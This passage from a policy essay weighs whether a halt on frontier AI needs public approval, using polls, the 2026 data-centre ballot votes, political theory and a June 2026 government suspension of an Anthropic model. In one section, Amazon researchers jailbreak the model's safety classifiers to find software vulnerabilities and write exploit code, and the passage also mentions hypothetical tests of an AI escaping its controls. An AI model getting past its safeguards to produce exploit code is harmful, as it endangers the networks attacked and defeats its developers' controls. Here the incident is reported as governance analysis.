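The timing of the two polls makes the gap between them harder to explain. Data for Progress released its results a day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and issued his warning. Public First began its interviews on 13 September, after a week of news about his resignation and about an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace. If the news had any effect, it should have raised support, but the later poll found less.

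The two polls also used different questions. Data for Progress is on the same side of politics as the bill's sponsors, and a pollster can influence a result through its choice of questions. It asked respondents to say yes or no to a pause that would last only until the government had set up safety rules. Public First also offered respondents the opposing position, that development should continue. People tend to agree with a proposal that a pollster puts to them, but less so when they have to reject an alternative.

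An older survey supports this explanation. For *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), Verasight told 1,509 adults that "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place", and 67% were in favour and 16% against. The respondents were adults, like Public First's, yet they were even more favourable than the likely voters in the Data for Progress poll.

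For *The AI Safety Majority*, the AI Policy Institute, which polls on advanced AI, asked 1,007 likely voters in June to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred required safety standards to an "outright" ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, but preferred a "temporary" ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. The different descriptions of the ban may explain some of the gap, but most of the people who chose a ban over no regulation must have preferred standards to either.

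The table sets these results beside two others. The last column leaves out everyone who was unsure or gave no answer.

| Choice put to respondents | Who answered | More cautious answer | Other answer | Cautious share of those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing AI down would be a good thing or a bad thing (Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026) | Adults | 55% | 13% | 81% |
| Support or oppose a temporary pause proposed by "some experts" (Verasight, 2025) | Adults | 67% | 16% | 81% |
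| A temporary ban or no regulation (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | Likely voters | 63% | 17% | 79% |
| Support or oppose a pause plus a ban on superintelligence (Data for Progress, September 2026) | Likely voters | 68% | 25% | 73% |
| Pause AI development or let it continue (Public First, September 2026) | Adults | 48% | 31% | 61% |
| Which is riskier: lightly regulated companies, or strict rules that might let China lead (RMG Research, March 2026) | Registered voters | 43% | 33% | 57% |
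| A ban or required safety standards (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | Likely voters | 21% | 66% | 24% |

The Reuters/Ipsos figures come from The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and the RMG Research figures from Napolitan News Service (2026). Someone could quote a respectable poll to claim either that the public demands a ban or that it rejects one.

Quinnipiac's four-way question suggests whose answers differ from poll to poll. Suppose, roughly, that all the polls reached the same public, and that the 30% who want to stop would support any kind of pause. Public First's 48% would then include that 30% and another 18 points from the 47% who want to slow down, or about two in five of them. The 68% in the Data for Progress poll would include about four in five. People in this group want something between a halt and the present pace, and when a pollster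 doesn't offer it, they choose whichever answer sounds closer. Their answers differ between polls without their changing their minds.

### What happens when opponents answer back

A campaign for a real moratorium would face well-funded opponents, and their best argument would probably be China. Mentioning China is not enough to turn most voters against caution. Balara (2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach to AI over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% considered safe and responsible development more important, against 23% for staying ahead of the rest of the world. But both questions described the cautious option with a pleasant word like "careful" or "safe". When RMG Research asked about "strict government regulations" that might make China the leader, only a plurality of 43% favored caution,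 with 23% unsure, and a moratorium would be stricter than those regulations. In addition, 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important for the United States to keep competing with China in AI, so many people who want companies to slow down do not want their country to fall behind.

Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* tested two replies to the same argument for building more data centres, which cited economic growth, local jobs and competition with China. A reply that accepted new data centres but called for consumer and environmental protections, and for tech companies to pay their fair share, beat the argument by 44 points. A reply that called for slowing or stopping construction beat it by only 4, though this reply also attacked tech billionaires, so the two differed in more than policy. Even so, the 40-point difference suggests that opponents of a moratorium would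 do well to concede the need for rules and argue only against stopping construction.

The Program for Public Consultation's questionnaires come closer to a real debate because they give people background on an issue and have them rate arguments before they judge a proposal. The questionnaire in Program for Public Consultation (2025) described both the benefits of AI and the fear that highly capable systems could become dangerous. The 80% support for a federal agency in the 2026 series is therefore some evidence that support for regulation would survive a campaign, but it does not show that support for a moratorium would. Support for the Swiss moratorium on genetically modified crops held up, but the Swiss gave up very little by adopting it.

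### How much voters care and how much they know

AI was still a low priority for most voters in early summer. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Since 25% held the first view without naming AI as a top issue, only about 2% did both. Voters who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely to name AI (roughly 7%) than voters overall (6%).

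Some respondents who expect AI to end humanity but care more about healthcare may not have thought about the question before the pollster called. Others may feel that worrying is pointless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he feared for his job and mentioned the film *Terminator*, but said there was nothing he could do to control AI. Public First's questions produced still higher numbers, with 17% believing that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity and another 46% seeing a significant or moderate risk. If even the 17% treated the danger as a personal emergency, AI would dominate American politics.

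Other rankings are consistent with Jain's. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on the September poll of 1,502 registered voters for an organization launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician who campaigns on AI safety. Voters of both parties thought the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI, but respondents ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about. In July, *Opposition to data centers growing* (Emerson College Polling, 2026) found that 84% of likely voters named threats to democracy, the economy, immigration or healthcare as their top issue, leaving at most 16% for AI and all other issues.

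Yet in May, 40% of voters told Fox News that AI regulation was extremely urgent and 37% that it was very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). The results are compatible because voters who rate one issue at a time can call every issue urgent. A ranking is the better guide to how people will vote because they must choose between AI and the price of food, as they do in an election.

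Voters who worry about AI often worry about misuse, the economy or privacy rather than losing control of it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that when voters have to choose between economic disruption and AI falling out of human control, they lean toward economic disruption as the greater concern. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that in April, 63% said AI hurts privacy and 56% said it hurts job creation. A moratorium on frontier training might incidentally address some of these worries, but it would leave today's chatbots, surveillance tools and hiring software in place.

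Some AI safety advocates cite an unconfirmed finding that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. They attribute it to the Seismic Foundation, which surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries. The comparison isn't reliable unless both surveys asked the same question in the same countries, and the claim as advocates repeat it does not establish that. Recent American polling shows no similar drop, though it asked a different question and so cannot refute the claim. Reuters/Ipsos found that the share of adults who think AI is bad for society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since it began asking in March.

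It is harder to measure how well people understand the proposals. In September, 69% had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), based on 5,154 adults, warns that using AI seems to raise people's confidence in their knowledge considerably faster than the knowledge itself. Verasight's question about a pause mentioned no computing threshold, no penalty and no end date. Voters need to know the drawbacks of a pause, such as whether it would delay a medical treatment or make their country dependent on foreign software, but they don't need to know what 10²⁵ operations means. If a poll question leaves out the drawbacks, the answers cannot show whether people would accept them.

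### AI in the November elections

Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This figure is not comparable with the 6% from five months earlier, because voters rated the subject rather than ranking it against others, and the question combined AI with data centres, which had become a fight over electricity bills. The 56% could also include people who chose a candidate for welcoming the industry.

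Some winners campaigned against the industry. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown took a Senate seat by 50% to 45.1% after calling the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". In Texas, the Democrat who won the governorship had called for an immediate moratorium on data centres. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), which reports both results, also quotes a professor in Ohio who found concern throughout the state about rising home electricity bills and a vulnerable power grid. In Alabama, the League of Conservation Voters spent $300,000 on advertisements that blamed higher bills on a Republican candidate's support for data centres, and he lost.

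None of these campaigns was about superintelligence. William Lawrence, a Democratic House candidate in Michigan, did call for a pause on AI models as well as data centres, and he warned of bioweapons and rogue AI hackers. But a vote in one congressional district cannot authorize a national pause.

There is also little sign that voters across the country chose the Democrats in order to halt AI. In the October AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 Americans trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. An NBC News poll in March had shown the same distrust of both parties (Washington Times, 2026).

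Campaign spending makes these results harder to interpret. A political committee aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had $125 million, while Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that Elon Musk spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates, a record for one donor in one election cycle. Most of what Musk supports has little to do with AI, so the full sum should not count as AI spending. In California, Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least 20% of contributions to the state's legislative races. Husted lost despite industry money, while Bores, whom Gold describes as a top target of the AI industry, lost his race for Congress. A loss like Bores's may reflect advertising budgets as much as voters' views on AI safety, and so may a win backed by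 heavy spending.

### The votes on data centres

Unlike the polls, the ballot measures were binding votes on specific texts. Counts vary, probably because trackers disagree about what to include. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local measures on 3 November, with voters favouring new limits or requirements in 40. Chen (2026), in *Ballot measures signal tougher local terms for data-center expansion*, gives Ballotpedia's tally for all of 2026 as 46 of the 47 measures decided. According to Mother Jones, 77% of voters rejected data centre development, and citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures.

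Voters most often approved a cap on a facility's electricity demand, particularly in the Midwest. The cap was typically 25 megawatts, which keeps out the largest AI campuses but allows an ordinary data centre. Other measures required voters' approval for large projects or imposed a short moratorium, in some cases of 180 days, while officials wrote new rules. Mother Jones therefore exaggerates when it writes that voters outside North Dakota either banned construction or halted every planned facility. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts at least six places that banned construction outright. In the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard, 76% and 77% voted for bans. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it.

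The single exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, where 325 of 430 voters rejected a measure requiring independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects. Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America* (2026) reports that a $3 billion AI campus had been under construction on the edge of town for more than a year, that the mayor expected it to bring in $1.65 million in taxes by 2028, and that the local chamber of commerce warned the measure could cost taxpayers over $300,000. This was not a vote for AI either, since a resident who feared superintelligence could have voted no because the campus would be there anyway.

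Surveys about data centres show more clearly why people voted as they did. In RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*, respondents gave their main concern as water use (18%), energy consumption (18%), wider environmental effects (14%) or negative views of AI itself (14%). Even that last group would include people who dislike AI for taking jobs or producing bad art. In March, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, with 72% citing electricity costs and 64% water, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). The Social Change Lab, a British research group, found a similar order in a randomized trial with 3,467 adults in March 2026. Of the AI harms that participants read about, environmental harm left them most ready to act, scoring 100 on the group's index, and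 human extinction came last with 14.

A vote authorizes the text on the ballot, whatever the voters' motives, so the residents of Urbana have as clear a mandate for their ban as the Swiss had for theirs. That mandate covers only land in Urbana. It is not approval for a different measure, such as a limit on training runs, because many of these voters would have no further objection to a company that brought its own power plant and used little water. Such a company could train a superintelligence nearby without breaking the rules they voted for.

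Local limits on data centers also do not add up to a national limit. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts into service by 2027. State law often protects projects that already have approval, and developers turned away by one town can try another. OpenAI and Anthropic are also looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, some of which would fit under the new caps.

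A statewide vote would be harder for companies to avoid than a local one. Ohio campaigners proposed one on data centres for 2026, but it did not qualify for the ballot. About half the American states let citizens put laws to a vote, including California, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters. A California initiative could ask voters directly about training runs above a stated size, which the data centre measures did not cover, though companies could still move the training to another state.

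## Experts and officials acting ahead of public opinion

By the end of 2026, voters had approved dozens of local limits on data centres, but no electorate had approved a halt to AI training. If premise 2 is right, governments must wait for that approval before imposing a halt. Yet legislators regularly vote on matters their constituents have never considered, and agencies ban chemicals most people have never heard of. People who consider such decisions legitimate can cite the judgement of representatives, the approval they expect from voters later, powers delegated by a legislature, or an emergency.

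### Representatives who use their own judgement

In November 1774, Edmund Burke won a seat in Parliament for Bristol. The city's other new member had said he would follow his voters' instructions, and Burke told the same crowd he would not. A representative owes his constituents "not his industry only, but his judgment", he said, and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. Members of Parliament hear the evidence and argue before they decide. Their debate would have little point if people hundreds of miles away, who had not heard the arguments, had already decided.

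On Burke's view, a legislator who has read the test results for a dangerous AI system may vote for a halt that none of her voters has asked for, though they may then vote her out. Burke himself supported freer trade with Ireland and relief for Catholics, both unpopular in his Bristol constituency, and he gave up the seat in 1780 when he saw he would lose it.

The British Parliament ended hanging for murder in the 1960s, although polls at the time found that roughly two-thirds or more of the public wanted to keep hanging. In December 1964 the House of Commons backed a bill from Sydney Silverman, a Labour backbencher, by 355 to 170 in a free vote, in which parties do not instruct their members. The resulting 1965 act suspended hanging for murder in Great Britain for five years, after which the old law would return unless both Houses voted to keep it out. Both Houses made the change permanent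 in December 1969, several months before the deadline and before the next general election.

Public opinion changed slowly. About three-quarters of people still favoured the death penalty in the mid-1980s, and the British Social Attitudes survey first found support below half in 2014. Voters had chances to punish the people responsible. In 1966 the uncle of a murdered child stood against Silverman on a promise to bring back hanging and won more than 5,000 votes, but Silverman kept his seat. The Commons rejected attempts to restore the death penalty in 1979, 1983 and 1994.

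If abolishing hanging counts as a drastic change, premise 2 implies that Parliament had no right to make it. Many people thought Parliament had decided wrongly, but few made that claim. A defender of premise 2 could answer that voters never had a clear chance to reverse the decision, because the main parties treated hanging as a matter of conscience and neither promised to restore it. Silverman's act also took a power away from the state, while a moratorium on AI would give the state a new one and threaten people with prison. Representatives surely have more freedom to restrain the government against the public's wishes than to restrain the public.

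### Acting on what voters will approve later

A trustee in Burke's sense can accept never winning the voters over. In her 2003 article "Rethinking Representation", the American political scientist Jane Mansbridge described officials who instead choose a policy because they expect voters to approve of it by the next election, whatever those voters wanted at the last one. She calls this anticipatory representation. For example, a mayor might dig up the main road in her first year because she expects people to like the new tramline in her fourth.

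Officials can also influence what people will think by the next election, which is a weakness as well as a strength. Mansbridge therefore cares about the quality of the argument between elections. Officials educate people when they give them sound information and let opponents answer, but manipulate them when they mislead them into agreement.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 fits this pattern fairly well. American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed in under two weeks that July to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The pollster Louis Harris found that about half of Americans approved of the treaty without reservation in July, and about four in five by September. Between the two polls, President Kennedy explained the treaty on television, helped organize a citizens' committee to promote it, and sent officials to Senate hearings, where the physicist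 Edward Teller argued against it. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September. None of the three has tested in the atmosphere since, though France did so until 1974 and China until 1980.

Kennedy was not very far ahead of the public. Scientists and peace groups had campaigned for years against radioactive fallout, and many parents knew that it was getting into milk. The United States also gave up little by signing the treaty, since the armed forces could go on testing underground. The episode is better evidence that leaders can turn hesitant approval into firm approval within a few months than that they can impose a policy the public rejects.

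A president who halted AI training would find it harder to win people over afterwards than one who stopped nuclear tests. Fallout in milk could be measured, and it declined after the nuclear tests stopped, but an AI catastrophe that never happened would leave nothing to measure. An official who counts on later approval would need other evidence to show voters, such as published tests in which an AI system escaped its controls and later tests in which better safeguards held.

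### Authority that a legislature has delegated

Elected politicians delegate many decisions to unelected officials, such as central bankers and drug regulators. If the legislature gave an agency the power to stop dangerous AI systems, the agency would not need to consult the public each time it used that power. It could claim legitimacy both from the legislature's vote and from solving the problem, which is called output legitimacy.

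Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy may do this. He had held such power himself and thought that legislatures gave it away too casually. Among his conditions for an agency insulated from day-to-day politics are these:

- Lawmakers can state the goal clearly enough to tell whether the agency is meeting it.
- The public's preferences about the goal are reasonably settled.
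- Politicians could not be trusted to stick to the goal if they kept the power themselves.
- The agency has tools that people can reasonably expect to work.
- The agency does not have to make big choices about who gains and who loses, or about society's values.

Tucker also wants the law to set out the agency's procedures, open its work to scrutiny, and settle in advance who decides what in an emergency. His conditions rest on the idea, which Rost draws from the wider literature on delegation, that handing over power works because the legislature can monitor the agency, judge its performance and take the power back.

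The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows delegation working well. Congress had authorized the Environmental Protection Agency in 1977 to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the stratosphere and endanger people. American officials already had a legal basis for acting at home, then, when they pressed for an international agreement. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the protocol that September and agreed to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The U.S. Senate approved the treaty unanimously the following March.

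The public helped bring about limits on CFCs, but mostly about a decade before the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987. Many Americans gave up CFC sprays in the mid-1970s, and the government banned most of them in 1978. No comparable popular movement pushed for the treaty itself. In Britain, whose government resisted deep cuts, the main consumer campaign against CFC sprays came in 1988, after the signing. The agreement became stricter over time, every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and countries have phased out about 99% of the substances it controls. Officials had a measurable goal, and because chemical companies had substitutes to sell, few people lost anything they valued.

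Congress has not passed a comparable law for AI, so an American official who halted AI training today could not claim that Congress had delegated the decision. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explains who should coordinate the stop or when the system may start again. A June 2026 US executive order on advanced AI expressly does not authorize mandatory approval of new models.

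Tucker's conditions also limit what Congress could sensibly delegate. An agency could test models for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and suspend those that failed. But an indefinite halt to all frontier training could make sick people wait longer for possible cures and cause a whole industry to lose its investment, and the polls show no settled public preference for it. Tucker would leave that kind of choice to elected politicians.

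### When waiting gives the decision away

Early one morning in February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, until an employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. Anyone may press the button without permission or special knowledge, because the danger is obvious and stopping is generally safe. Holding a vote first would have meant deciding to let the escalator run in the meantime.

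The argument from emergency applies the same reasoning to governments. In the seventeenth century, John Locke thought that rulers could sometimes be justified in acting for the public good without a law, or even against one, such as by pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire next door. If rulers wait for the public to decide, the fire will spread before it can. Someone who thinks a company is a few months from building an uncontrollable superintelligence will make the same argument about AI.

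Locke's example of justified emergency power was pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire that was already burning next door, where everyone in the street could see it. With AI, the official who claims the emergency power is usually also the person who says there is an emergency. If saying so were enough to justify using the power, a government could suspend any industry it disliked.

Emergency powers also tend to outlast the emergency. The British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act about a week after the Birmingham pub bombings of November 1974. Governments kept renewing or replacing the act until 2000, when Parliament passed a permanent law. President Carter declared a national emergency in November 1979 because Iran was holding American diplomats hostage. The hostages came home in January 1981, and presidents were still renewing the emergency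 more than forty years later.

Congress had tried to prevent this with a 1976 law that let the two houses end an emergency by a simple majority without the president's agreement. But after a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, such a vote needed the president's signature, and in 2019 President Trump vetoed an attempt to end his emergency at the Mexican border. An order can therefore survive the opposition of both houses if it stays in force until somebody stops it, instead of needing a majority vote in the legislature for each renewal.

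Even regular votes may not keep emergency powers temporary. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and parliament extended it six times over two years. It ended only after parliament had written some of the powers into ordinary law.

### Why knowing better is not enough

The philosopher David Estlund denies that officials gain authority by being right about the danger, even if they are. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. He imagines a citizen replying to an expert who claims the right to rule, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Similarly, knowing exactly what a patient should eat does not give a doctor the right to control his diet.

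Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics than others, but he argues that citizens can reasonably disagree about who those people are. A government that puts one group of experts in charge therefore forces everyone else to accept a ranking they have good reason to dispute. Robert Dahl's objection to rule by "guardians", as Rost summarizes it, is the more practical one that nobody has ever identified a group with the knowledge and virtue the job would require.

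This is a strong objection to rule by AI researchers, but a weaker one to a legislature that listens to them. Members of Congress have authority because voters elected them under rules that apply to everyone, not because they understand neural networks. Estlund also allows for authority in emergencies. In one of his examples, a flight attendant starts giving orders to help the injured after a plane crash. Estlund argues that a passenger who refuses to accept her authority, which is limited to the rescue, is still bound by it because refusing would be wrong.

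Cristina Lafont, another philosopher, criticizes what she calls shortcuts in *Democracy Without Shortcuts* (2020). These are proposals to improve political decisions by moving them from ordinary citizens to experts or small groups chosen by lot. Citizens must then defer blindly, obeying decisions they can neither examine nor influence. Lafont thinks this is unfair to them and unlikely to work, because most policies need the cooperation of the people living under them. If the public's views do not change, better decisions made without the public will not produce a better society.

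Someone could use Lafont's argument to defend premise 2, but she does not require a popular vote before every important decision. She defends courts that can strike down laws because a citizen who brings a case can force the government to justify itself and can start a public debate. Deference is blind when people can neither see the reasons for a decision nor challenge it. Publishing the evidence for a halt and giving people a quick way to contest it would largely meet her objection, but only if officials then made a serious effort to persuade the public.

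### The human cloning comparison

PauseAI wants to build a mass movement but concedes that one has not always been necessary. Da Rui and Fournes write that governments agreed to earlier international moratoria, "such as the one on human cloning", that had no strong political constituency behind them.

The human cloning example is weaker than it sounds, because no binding worldwide moratorium exists. In 2005 the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Many countries have passed their own bans, but the United States has no federal one. Officials also had public opinion on their side. After scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997, polls found that about nine in ten Americans objected to cloning people. Governments did not need the public to organize, since few companies stood to make money from human cloning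 and no army wanted it.

Da Rui and Fournes argue that AI should be treated differently because companies and governments have very strong incentives to continue developing it and the stakes are very high. They think only a constituency can overcome the resulting resistance to reaching and enforcing a treaty. Their point about incentives is convincing. Chemical companies could accept limits on CFCs because they could sell other products, but a company that gives up frontier AI has no substitute that would bring in comparable revenue.

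But high stakes could equally be a reason for officials to act sooner. Like PauseAI's wider case for a mandate, the argument is practical, so it gives no reason to think that a government that managed without public pressure would be doing anything wrong. In June 2026, one government stopped an AI system within one evening, without a movement pushing for it.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations to use in defending computer networks. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write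 code demonstrating how to exploit one.

Amazon told the government. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the first senior official to hear of it, and the government ran its own tests. Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes one official as saying that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes.

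That afternoon Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting on President Trump's instructions, sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give foreign nationals access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Since the company could not check its users' nationality, it had to switch both models off for everyone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick to point this out, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

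#### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on export law. The Commerce Department can send a company a confidential "is informed" letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting a particular item. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that officials had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

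The letter, published four days later, settled some doubts but raised as many others. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. Commerce also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

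A larger difficulty is that Anthropic may not have been exporting anything. American law treats handing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, but only if the technology is released. Fable's users type questions and get answers, while the model's weights and source code stay on Anthropic's servers. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought the existing law did not cover it.

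The government could have replied that foreign companies can train their own models on another model's answers, so access might reveal some of the technology after all. Rozenshtein suggested that an answer containing information needed for a cyberattack might itself count as controlled technology. He called the government's authority plausible, though he wrote before the letter became public. Harvard Law Review judged the legal backing "novel and uncertain". No court ruled on the question. Legion, a legal technology company, sued on 23 June, but Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reports that it withdrew its claims in July because the order had been lifted.

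#### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, did not deny that governments should be able to block unsafe models. The company wanted them to do this under a statute, through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and complained that the letter gave no specific reasons.

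Anthropic also disputed the danger. It wrote that the technique had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that people already knew about, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, and no company can prevent every narrow one. Anthropic argued that if the government withdrew every model with a flaw of this size, no company could release a new model.

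David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave a different account. He said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon usable, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model, and that the company had put its product ahead of safety. Outside experts mostly could not judge between these accounts because the government published no test results, but a group of cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same problem.

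The government's motives were also in doubt. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The Secretary of Defense publicly celebrated the new order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that Commerce could have explained the threat, what Anthropic had to do about it, and whether other models faced the same treatment, and that doing so would have ended speculation that it was targeting one company.

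#### How access came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, hoping to show that it had already solved the problem. According to an official quoted by Axios, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency (NSA) told the company that its changes were not good enough. Anthropic then trained a new classifier. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

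The agency heads gave their approval one by one. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after it became unavailable. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

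OpenAI had meanwhile held back its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. When it got permission for a limited preview, it said such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). No statute required OpenAI to wait, but a company that had watched Anthropic lose its best product overnight might hesitate to refuse.

In June, officials showed that they could quickly stop a frontier model and restore it in stages as the evidence improved, but not that they had the right to do so. They also stopped people from using an existing model because it might help hackers, a much smaller step than preventing every company from training a stronger one.

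### When acting first is defensible

A reader of Estlund's and Lafont's objections would expect most of the faults in the June directive, and lawmakers could avoid these faults. Someone who halts AI development before the public has decided should meet the following conditions.

1. **Legal authority.** The legislature gave the power beforehand, or passes the halt itself. This answers the question of who made the official boss.
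2. **Published reasons.** People can see the evidence, apart from details that would help an attacker. Otherwise they are deferring blindly.
3. **Equal treatment.** The order covers every system that poses the same danger, so that officials cannot use it against a company they dislike.
4. **An end date.** The halt lapses on its own unless the legislature renews it.
5. **Independent review.** A court or panel can examine the evidence, including secret evidence, and reach a decision while it still matters.
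6. **A later vote.** Elected representatives vote on any extension, and a long extension waits until voters have had an election in which to reward or punish them.

Suppose Congress considers a halt to all training runs above 10²⁵ operations, though no election has been fought on the subject. One version lasts 90 days and the other has no end date. The table compares both with the June directive.

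| Condition | June 2026 directive | 90-day halt by statute | Halt by statute with no end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Disputed | Clear | Clear |
| Published reasons | Officials described a jailbreak but released no test results | Hearings and published evidence | The same, though the evidence would go out of date |
| Equal treatment | Two models from one company | Every run above the limit | Every run above the limit |
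| End date | None fixed in advance | Day 90 | None |
| Independent review | Agencies checked the company's fix, but no court ruled | Useful only if reviewers report within weeks | Possible, but the halt continues meanwhile |
| Later vote | None | Congress must vote to continue | Congress must vote to stop |

The 90-day halt can meet every condition, so premise 2 is false for measures like it. Congress set a similar period for a graver matter in the War Powers Resolution of 1973. Under that law, a president who sends forces into hostilities without approval must withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress agrees, with up to 30 more days to get them out safely. Presidents have often avoided the limit by arguing that it didn't apply, as President Obama did over Libya in 2011, so an AI statute would need to define plainly what has to stop.

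A 90-day halt is too short to obtain a public mandate. Ireland's abortion referendum, for example, took place more than a year after a citizens' assembly voted to recommend it. But 90 days is long enough to test the strongest models, hold hearings and let Congress decide with better information. A 90-day halt also does much less harm than a long one. At 170,000 deaths a day, the delay could lead to at most about 15 million deaths, equivalent to 0.19 percentage points of extinction risk. Someone who starts from a 10% risk could easily think the halt worthwhile, while someone who starts from 0.38% would have to believe that three months of work could halve the risk.

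The halt could become permanent through repeated renewals, like those of the French state of emergency. Congress could guard against this by allowing only one renewal and requiring a new law, passed after the next election, for any longer halt.

A halt with no end date is harder to defend. It would still be an ordinary law, which representatives are entitled to pass on their own judgement, so a lack of public demand would not by itself make it illegitimate. But supporters could pass it by a narrow margin in a frightening month, and opponents would then need both houses and the president to repeal it. The same halt ordered by an official without a statute would fail almost every condition, and the next president could cancel it in a day.

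Like an open-ended halt on AI, the test ban and the Montreal Protocol had no end date, and hardly anyone now doubts their legitimacy. They had other safeguards: elected bodies approved them in public, a country can leave the test ban on three months' notice, and scientists reassess the ozone evidence at least every four years. A halt on AI with similar safeguards would be much easier to justify, although people would have to give up far more than they did under either treaty.

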